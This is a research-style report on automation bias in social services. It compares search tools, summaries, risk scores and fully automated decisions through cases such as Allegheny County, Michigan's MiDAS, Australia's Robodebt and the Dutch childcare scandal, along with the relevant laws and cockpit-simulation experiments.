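# Decision support and automated decisions in social services: does reading the raw records prevent automation bias?

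## What is being compared: tools that inform a caseworker and tools that decide

Social services agencies decide who receives a benefit, which unemployed people get a place on a training scheme, and whether a phone call from someone worried about a child leads to an investigation. Many now use software for some of this work. Decision support software gives a person information, a score or advice, and the person makes the decision. In automated decision-making, the software's output takes effect without anyone weighing the case. Both draw on raw records, meaning the material as someone first recorded it, such as a hotline report, an interview transcript, a case note or a database entry.

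Both kinds of tool make mistakes. Agencies often answer that the caseworker can still read the original records, and will therefore notice a mistake and overrule it. Researchers can test this claim, but it doesn't specify whether the caseworker actually reads the records, or when. A caseworker who opens a file after seeing the tool's answer may read it differently from one who starts with the file.

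### One report, five tools

Thea Snow's essay *Human vs Machine*, published by the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes a social worker called Molly who takes calls about children's welfare in a London borough. Staff in such teams told Snow that their employers expect them to get through 10 to 15 cases a day. In one of Snow's examples, a caller reports that a girl has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. In an invented addition to that example, the agency's files hold a case note from last spring, in which a health visitor wrote that the mother's former partner was living in the home again, although a court had barred him from it. Molly's team must either screen the report in, sending it for investigation, or screen it out, closing it without an investigation.

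Suppose Molly has only a search tool. She types in the family's name, gets a list of records, and chooses whether to open the health visitor's note. She sees the original words and makes every decision, including what to read. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a tool like this, called Client View. The training slides in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Client View Overview* (2025) show staff how to find a client, open the record and understand the person's service history. Before the county adopted a risk score in 2016, it required hotline screeners to review all the relevant information and pass it to a supervisor. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) says screeners found it hard to access, read and make sense of all the available information. A search can also mislead by returning nothing. If the database holds the family under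 two identity numbers, a search on one may miss the note filed under the other.

A summary is new text that software writes to condense the raw records. Molly now reads half a page instead of the file. This saves her a good deal of time if the summary mentions the former partner, but if it doesn't, nothing on her screen shows the omission, and only someone who opens the note will discover it. Some summaries link each statement to the page or passage behind it, but these source links do little to reveal what the software left out. The IBM Center for The Business of Government favours AI that synthesises complex case histories, arguing that it relieves staff of administrative work without automating decisions about child safety. Molly does still make the decision, but she bases it on information that software selected.

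A risk score is a number that software computes from past data to predict an outcome, such as a child's removal from home. In Allegheny County, a screener enters the details of a report and runs the software, which combines more than 100 predictors for each child from sources that include child protection, mental health services and jail bookings. In the version used until November 2018, the screener then saw the highest score for any child on the report, on a scale of 1 to 20. A model built on administrative data has no obvious place for a sentence in a health visitor's note about who is living in the house. Molly would see the score, but could still open the note and would still make the decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that staff use the score alongside their own experience, to "support, not replace"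 their judgment. US federal policy now favours such models. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families, promotes them for hotline screening and for the oversight of open investigations.

Some agencies go further and require staff to get approval before they override the software's recommendation. Allegheny County labels its highest scores "mandatory" screen-ins, but supervisors may override them at their discretion, and the county documents and reviews the overrides. From August 2016 to November 2018, supervisors screened in 61% of the reports in that category. Allegheny's label pushes staff only toward investigation. Molly would face the reverse if her software recommended closing the report and she had to write out her reasons and get a manager's signature to investigate. She would see the same information as before,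 but investigating would take more work than closing the report, which would take one click.

In an automatic decision, the software closes the report, and Molly sees it only if the caller complains or an auditor happens to select the case. Anyone with a password could still read the health visitor's note in the database, but they have no reason to. At Allegheny's hotline, by contrast, a supervisor decides on each report. The main examples of automatic decisions come from benefit agencies. The law distinguishes these decisions from decision support largely by whether there is meaningful human involvement, which requires a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

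Human factors researchers describe a sequence like this as a rising "degree of automation". *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, for example, ranks a general alarm below one that identifies the problem, and ranks that alarm below a system that also advises on a response. The scale does not measure how far a tool comes between a caseworker and the records. A summary ranks low because it recommends nothing, but Molly reads it instead of the file, whereas a risk score ranks higher and leaves the file as it was.

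### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on its lack of a warning, when available information shows that the machine is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in almost the same way, as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka divided the resulting errors into two kinds. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it. An error of commission happens when a person follows a machine's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

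Molly commits an error of omission if no alert appears and she therefore never looks for the note about the former partner. She commits an error of commission in Snow's own version of the case, where the software rates the bruised girl as low risk and Molly closes the report despite her misgivings. A fact missing from a machine-written summary is a fault in the summary, and it becomes a human error of omission only if the reader could have found the fact and did not look.

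The definition covers only information that was "available". If the health visitor never wrote the note, or wrote it in the wrong family's file, Molly's decision may be just as bad, but it is not automation bias, and more reading would not have prevented it. People also overlook things without any machine, so Skitka compared participants who had an automated aid with participants who had none, on the same events. The equivalent for a hotline would be to find out how often screeners missed such notes before the software was introduced.

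Under-reliance, also called algorithm aversion, means ignoring machine output that is correct and useful. In another of Snow's examples, Molly leaves the software's briefing unread because she resents it and trusts her 15 years of experience more. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the usual causes: people overestimate their own abilities, remember the machine's past errors, cannot see how it works, or already dislike automation. Under-reliance can do as much harm as automation bias. The software might raise an alarm about the girl based on hospital and jail records that Molly has no time to look up, and Molly might close the report on a hunch.

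### Why agreement with a tool proves little

Agencies can easily count how often staff agree with their software, but a high rate is not a sign of automation bias, because careful staff will also usually agree with an accurate tool. Suppose a tool is right in 98 of every 100 cases. A screener who reads every file closely and always reaches the right answer will agree with it 98% of the time, while one who clicks "accept" every time without opening a file will agree 100% of the time. Only the 2 cases in which the tool is wrong reveal the difference between them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly argues that users who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well, but are complying with it rather than telling good advice from bad.

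According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), judging how a person relies on software requires knowing whether the person was right before seeing the advice, whether the advice was right, and whether the person then changed their mind. Over-reliance means giving up a correct judgment to follow wrong advice, while under-reliance means keeping a wrong judgment despite correct advice. If the person and the software agreed from the start, an observer cannot conclude anything about reliance.

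A low agreement rate is no better as evidence. Supervisors in Allegheny County declined to investigate 39% of the reports that the software had labelled mandatory, so they did not follow the label blindly, but the figure doesn't show whether they overrode it in the right cases.

So the test is what people do when the tool is wrong. Agencies seldom know which outputs are wrong, so researchers often plant deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, in the output and count how many the reviewers catch. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes a stricter measure that counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. This isolates the machine's influence well, but it excludes anyone who looked at the output before forming a view, and on a busy hotline that may be most of the staff.

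### Counting the errors that get through

For an agency, the number of mistakes that survive review depends on the software and the reviewers together:

uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of cases, e is the machine's error rate, and c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct. The figures below are invented.

| | Weaker tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
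| Machine error rate (e) | 9% | 2% |
| Machine errors | 90 | 20 |
| Share caught (c) | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 54 | 4 |
| Uncaught errors | 36 | 16 |

Reviewers are much worse at checking with the better tool, but fewer mistakes reach families. This would be true even with no checking, because the better tool makes only 20 errors. A smaller improvement in the tool can let more mistakes through. If e falls only from 9% to 5% while c drops from 60% to 20%, uncaught errors rise from 36 to 40. An agency cannot tell which of these situations it is in if it knows only how accurate its software is, or only how diligent its staff are.

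The two rates also move together. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, selected the candidate it recommended more often, and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort, represented by a number C between 0 and ½. The recruiter checks only when the probability that a candidate is good, given the AI's signal, lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter checks when the probability is between 10% and 90%. With a more precise AI, more candidates fall outside that range, and the recruiter decides those cases without checking.

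Checking less can be a reasonable choice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who knows the true error rate of AI drafts and weighs the time spent checking against the time an uncaught error would take to fix later. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to fix and 600 minutes to clean up later, the sensible worker lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the drafts are wrong 9% of the time or 2%. As the error rate drops from 9% to 2%, c in the formula falls from about 91% to about 58%, so the better tool saves time but doesn't reduce the number of uncaught errors. It is doubtful that this model describes a hotline, because it assumes the worker takes the consequences of an uncaught error into account, and when a screener closes the wrong report, those consequences fall mostly on a child.

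Other findings suggest that c drops even when people mean to look. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, where 10% of the images contained targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pay does not easily solve this problem. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as machine errors become rarer.

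The formula leaves out the mistakes reviewers make by overriding correct outputs. If they override a share w of the correct outputs, they add N × (1 − e) × w mistakes. Suppose a manager urges staff using the better tool to be more suspicious, and they catch 60% of errors instead of 20%. Uncaught errors fall from 16 to 8. But if the staff also overturn just 2% of the 980 correct outputs, they create about 20 new mistakes while preventing 8. (These numbers are also invented.) The more accurate the tool, the fewer errors there are to catch and the more correct outputs there are to overturn by mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes from earlier research on reliance that tests must measure both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone. A plain count of mistakes also gives a needless investigation the same weight as an overlooked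 injury, though the two are not equally serious.

It is harder to decide what counts as a machine error in a risk score than in a summary. A reader can compare a summary with the file and see that it omits a former partner. A risk score is a probability, and a low score for a child who later comes to harm need not be an error, because some children at low risk do come to harm. The clear errors are scores that the software computed from wrong or missing data.

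### Three versions of the safeguard

When an agency answers that caseworkers still have the original records, it may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the records are available. To support it, an agency would have to show that staff can open the complete original from the screen where they work, and that their caseload leaves them time to do so. The time requirement is easy to neglect. Allegheny County estimates that a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes of work. At 10 to 15 cases a day, Molly would have about that long for each, including the time she needs to ring the family, the school or the doctor. Availability is the only one of these claims that can be true of an automatic decision, because no caseworker takes part before the decision takes effect.

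A stronger claim is that caseworkers read the records. Logs of which documents staff opened, and for how long, are partial evidence of this, since staff can open a document without reading it. Seeded errors give better evidence if the correct information appears only in the raw record, because a reviewer who catches such an error has almost certainly read it. Surveys are hard to interpret. When evaluators asked Allegheny's screeners whether they searched the records more thoroughly after a high score, more than 60% answered "rarely" or "never". Most of those who did not search further said either that the score already drew on the same data or that they had finished their searches earlier. Screeners who give the first explanation are relying on the score in place of the record, but those who give the second may have done what the safeguard requires, and reading the records before seeing the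 score is the better order.

The strongest claim is that caseworkers read the records before they see the machine's output. The reasoning is that someone who already has a view of the case can check a wrong answer against it. Time stamps can show that a caseworker opened the file first, but not that the order made any difference. To test that, researchers need a record of the caseworker's own judgment from before the output appeared. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that without one, nobody can separate reliance on a machine from what the person would have decided anyway. Researchers also need a randomly assigned comparison group that sees the output first, enough cases in which the tool is wrong, and a count of wrong overrides and minutes spent in both groups. Reading first may add little time when the tool produces a risk score, because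 the screener had to look at the report in any case, but when the tool produces a summary, reading first uses up nearly all the time that the agency bought the summary to save.

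## Fully automated benefit decisions and where the law draws the line

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system run by the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan issued tens of thousands of findings of unemployment benefit fraud. The agency called it the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Many findings took effect without anyone at the agency considering the case, while staff played some part in others. The state later reviewed both kinds and published an error rate for each.

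### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS looked for mismatches between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that people had claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, according to the 2020 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had agreed to electronic correspondence and 14 if they used the post. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency had written, and none of them could establish what a claimant had intended.

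After a finding, the software sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the system intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she did not reply. A year later it charged her $7,095 for the benefits and a $28,380 penalty. In the questionnaire it used at the time, the agency did not explain what it suspected or warn that not replying would count as fraud.

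Some mismatches came from how the software calculated income. According to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a 2018 opinion in the same litigation, MiDAS used an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. Someone who worked in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have been earning in March. Other errors came from missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people without having all the information it needed.

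The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to have examiners review decisions that MiDAS recommended. Under that plan, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been less work. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh, so it is unclear how many wrong findings the examiners would have stopped.

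### What the state's review found

The figure that people usually quote for MiDAS is 93%. It comes from an early stage of the review, when the state had looked at 22,427 findings made by the computer alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state overturned 20,965 of them and upheld 1,462. The final results, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed:

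| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The error rate was roughly half as high in cases with human involvement, but that involvement may not explain the difference, because cases were not assigned to investigators at random. Claimants who ignored the questionnaire got an automatic finding, so the computer-only group probably contains many people who had moved house or no longer checked their account. The investigators may also have received cases with better evidence. The review left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved by appealing, and there is no breakdown of these by group.

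The reviewers worked for the agency that had made the original findings and knew its software had been discredited, so they may have been more willing to reverse the software's findings than a colleague's. An investigator's file would also have contained more notes and documents supporting the finding, whether or not it was right.

Even the division into two groups is uncertain. In May 2017, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported more than 20,000 computer-only cases and roughly 28,000 with "some level of staff involvement". By August the computer-only group had grown to 40,195 and the other had shrunk. Court records show that individual cases could be hard to classify. A state witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. In the system's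 log, a staff login had opened her cases, but the decisions were marked "batch", meaning an automatic step. Those steps followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The 44% figure is still alarming, because it means that the state later judged about 9,900 fraud findings to be wrong, even after the cases had gone to an investigator. But we can't use it to calculate what share of the software's errors the investigators caught (the c in the formula for uncaught errors), because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding and so left out everyone the investigators cleared. Suppose the software flagged 1,000 people and was wrong about 850 of them, as in the computer-only group. If investigators confirmed all 150 correct flags, and 44% of their findings were still wrong, they must have let through about 118 wrong flags and caught the other 732, or 86%. But if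 the agency sent them only stronger cases, of which 44% were wrong from the start, a 44% error rate in their findings would mean that they caught none.

How staff handled the cases matters more than whether they took part. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the software, which required a finding of fraud if a claimant had not replied. Two companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that the plaintiffs could not sue because the software had not decided their cases alone. The court rejected this argument because the agency had applied the same rules to all the plaintiffs. Staff who follow such a rule are obeying their employer rather than trusting a machine, so they are not showing automation bias. Reading more of the records would not have changed the result unless staff were also allowed to depart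 from the rule.

The wage records would not have settled most of these cases either. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An investigator who compared the employer's figures with the claim would have confirmed that the software was right about the overpayment. The error was the accusation of intent, and the investigator would usually have had to talk to the claimant to discover it.

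### Robodebt: averaging without the staff checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme, meant to recover overpaid benefits, also relied on averaged income. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran for about four years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that the report had been correct, and demanded repayment if they did not.

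Dana, an invented claimant, earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of $600 each time. Her income for the tax year is $26,000, so the software counts $1,000 as her income in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100, the software calculates that Dana was entitled to only $150 a fortnight and was overpaid by $450. Over 13 fortnights the debt comes to $5,850, and a 10% penalty raises it to $6,435. In fact she owes nothing, because Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

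The agency had compared tax and benefit data for years, but it had previously used a mismatch only as a reason to open the file. According to the public inquiry's account, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, read them, and contacted the recipients. If that did not explain the mismatch, they required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. An officer handling Dana's case would have learned that she stopped work in December.

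Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments in its first three target years. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and the agency deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the pilots, so officials could have foreseen that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people of them.

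Restoring the staff alone would not have fixed the scheme. In 2015 the agency ran a manual version, but its officers also relied on the tax data when a person failed to respond. The older procedure had protected people like Dana because it required officers to get the missing pay records before raising a debt.

### The Netherlands: a file without a reason

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials manually checked the applications that software had given the highest risk scores. The Dutch tax authority began using this software in 2013, and one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had scored so highly.

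An official in this position could read the whole file and still have no way to check the software, because a bare risk score contains nothing specific to compare with the records. Michigan's software at least produced findings about particular wages, which someone could have checked against an employer's records. Some of the Dutch officials might have objected if they had seen that nationality had raised a family's score, but nothing in the family's own papers would have shown this. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

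The officials also could not form their own view of a file before learning how the software had rated it, because they received only files it had flagged as risky. An agency could hide the rating by mixing in files chosen at random, although staff would then spend time on families whom nobody suspected.

Close reading could even make things worse, because an official who searched a file for mistakes would often find one. The authority applied the benefit rules so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The software influenced who came under scrutiny, but much of the harm came from how officials and courts interpreted the law.

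### How the law tells a decision from advice

After MiDAS, Michigan prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches. The lawsuits were more about whether people had received proper notice. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The court reasoned that the remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and that no clearly established law required more.

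The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also uses the word "solely". Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts and explicit consent. A more important exception for benefit agencies covers decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

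Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This comes close to a legal duty to read the records, but the guidelines don't specify whether the employee should read them before or after seeing the software's answer.

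The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's reach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the applicant would lack legal protection, because the bank would usually be unable to explain the score and SCHUFA could deny having made a decision.

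This reasoning could extend to risk scores in social services, although SCHUFA passed its score to another organisation, whereas an agency that scores families and then acts on the scores could not attribute the decision to anyone else. The EU court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. Decisions by careful staff who nearly always agree with an accurate tool might therefore fall under Article 22, even if the staff show no automation bias.

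The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with a test of whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Parliament did not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Act gives agencies more freedom to automate, but they must tell people about automated decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records.

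Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, so it applies to a risk score even if an official makes the final decision. Departments must assess each system's likely impact and assign it to one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive binds federal departments, but provinces run most child protection services.

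The EU's AI Act also applies to software that only advises. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are classified as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. The article mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. This requirement is weak because a supplier could meet it with a warning on the screen, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch.

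These obligations do not yet apply. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for standalone high-risk systems, which include benefit tools, is 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The previous date was 2 August 2026.

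### Does a summary differ from an index?

These rules are hard to apply to AI summaries, because a summary recommends nothing and a person still decides. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task and do not profile people, and a supplier might argue that a summary tool is one of them. In March 2026 the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. It examines two AI tools that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses in asylum cases, one of which summarises interviews.

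The barristers start from the rule that an asylum decision-maker must consider everything material to the claim. They imagine an index of the paragraphs in a transcript that mention torture, which would help the official do this by pointing to the applicant's own words. The Home Office's tools instead "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", and that text may omit a relevant fact. In their view, it is not enough that the software processed the fact, because the law places the duty on the official. An official who relies on the summary instead of the transcript may therefore make an unlawful decision without knowing that anything was missing.

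The barristers see no such problem if the official properly considers all the source material, and they do not think that officials are currently handing the decision over to the software. So the legality of a decision depends on whether the official reads the records in practice. The Home Office wants the tools to save time, and the barristers find it hard to see how that would happen if officials also had to check each summary against the full transcript. They suspect that officials are not required to do so, but the Home Office has said, in answer to a freedom of information request, that the summary does not remove the requirement to review the full transcript.

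The barristers recommend clear guidance that officials may not rely on the summaries alone, technical measures that require officials to view the source material, and an audit trail of each step. They also argue that asylum seekers have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case, and to see the summary. An applicant may spot a missing fact more easily than an official, because she knows what she said.

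In June 2026, the legal scholar Johari took the distinction further, arguing that a summary reconstructs testimony instead of retrieving it. On this view, the record is already corrupted when the official begins to read. That is true only if the official reads the summary first or reads nothing else, because the transcript is unchanged.

The distinction between writing and indexing is also less clear than it appears in the opinion. If an index lists three paragraphs about torture and overlooks a fourth, an official who reads only the listed paragraphs is just as certain to miss the fact. An index cannot misstate what the applicant said, and the official sees at least some of the surrounding text. But neither tool shows what it has left out, and officials may trust a list of exact paragraph numbers more than they should. The opinion is also an argument commissioned by a campaigning organisation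 and based on public information, and no court has ruled on it.

### Can people do what these rules expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly lack the ability to provide the oversight these policies call for. In the experiments he reviews, people judged the quality of an algorithm's advice poorly and often overrode it in the wrong cases. Telling them to use their discretion or giving them explanations of the output did not reliably help.

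Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency adopts the tool. Under this scheme, Michigan would have had to test beforehand how many wrong accusations its investigators stopped, rather than rely on their mere presence.

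Johann Laux accepts much of this evidence but draws a less pessimistic conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that overseers often fail because they lack competence or have bad incentives, and that institutions can be built on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He distinguishes people whose participation is necessary to make a decision from people who correct it afterward, and argues that each role needs its own safeguards. His view is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, and the two differ mainly over how much to expect from better design.

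Another reply is that involving a person serves purposes besides catching errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several, such as protecting people's dignity and making someone accountable for the result. A parent facing a demand for money may want to explain herself to a person, even one who is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep a caseworker, but it doesn't ensure that the caseworker will notice a wrong score.

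The older Australian procedure suggests a better answer to Green. The compliance officers asked employers for pay records that showed when a person had worked, so they did not have to sense that an average was misleading. They were useful because they obtained information that the software did not have. Green's criticism applies much more strongly to a caseworker who has only a file and a score and must notice unaided that the two do not match.

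## Laboratory experiments in which people had the raw data and still followed the machine

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied people who can check a machine's answer against the raw data, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. The machine gives an answer that conflicts with the instruments beside it, and the person has to notice. This task is much easier than a caseworker's because there are only a few readings to check and the correct answer is never in doubt. If reading the raw data is enough to prevent automation bias, it should do so in these experiments.

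### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment of this kind in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

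There were 100 events, and the aid handled 88 of them correctly. On six, it gave no prompt although the instruments called for a response, so a student who relied on it would make an error of omission. On another six, it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and a student who obeyed made an error of commission. Skitka gives these averages in the report for NASA:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
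|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed (6 events) | 3.9 (65%) | no prompts |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one of the students with the aid followed none of the six wrong prompts, and 23% followed all six. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it gave correct notice of events 81% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Those who agreed most strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of the wrong prompts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports Skitka's explanations, which include that people like mental shortcuts and tend to put in less effort when they share a job, even with a computer.

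The 3% figure makes the unaided students look more accurate than they were, because on the silent events the researchers counted any button press as noticing, even if it was the wrong button. On ordinary events, where only the right response counted, the same students were correct about 82% of the time. But the researchers scored both groups the same way, so the lenient scoring doesn't explain the gap between 3% and 41%.

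Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right (0.13 per event) and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed (0.52 per event). If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped improving their overall results once it failed on about 20% of events. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that people in a simulated air traffic control task were also more accurate with a correct aid than when working manually, and made more errors with an incorrect one.

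An agency could try to avoid the loss by ordering staff to check. Skitka tested this in a follow-up with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's prompts against the instruments, and followed an average of 3.8 of the 6 wrong ones. A second group was told that they must check, and followed 3.3, a difference small enough to be chance. A third group also heard an explanation of automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. They followed 2.6, a real improvement, but missed just as many events when the aid was silent. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, although that person also had to solve arithmetic problems, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties.

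### Professional pilots

Professional pilots, who have more at stake than students and know how to fly, also followed a false warning when they had the data to check it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which present flight information on computer screens. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterward, the pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

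So the pilots knew the correct procedure and did not follow it. No group flew without the warning system, but a study by other researchers provides a rough comparison. In that study, 75% of crews with a checklist that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when describing their decisions, tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any agency that relies on written reasons to show that staff have read the file, because a screener who follows a score may, when explaining her decision, sincerely cite supporting evidence that she never saw in the records.

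The researchers also tried to make pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more often and make fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, but it is just as likely that careful pilots already feel accountable. In that case, an agency could not produce the same result by telling staff that they are responsible.

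### Opening every reading and missing the fault

These studies measured what people did, but not whether they had looked at the instruments first. Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch of the Berlin Institute of Technology measured both by hiding each reading until the participant clicked on it and logging the clicks.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes two such experiments. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on and they had to find the cause and order a repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared. An automated aid displayed a diagnosis along with the alarm for 42 of the students, while the other 14 worked without the aid.

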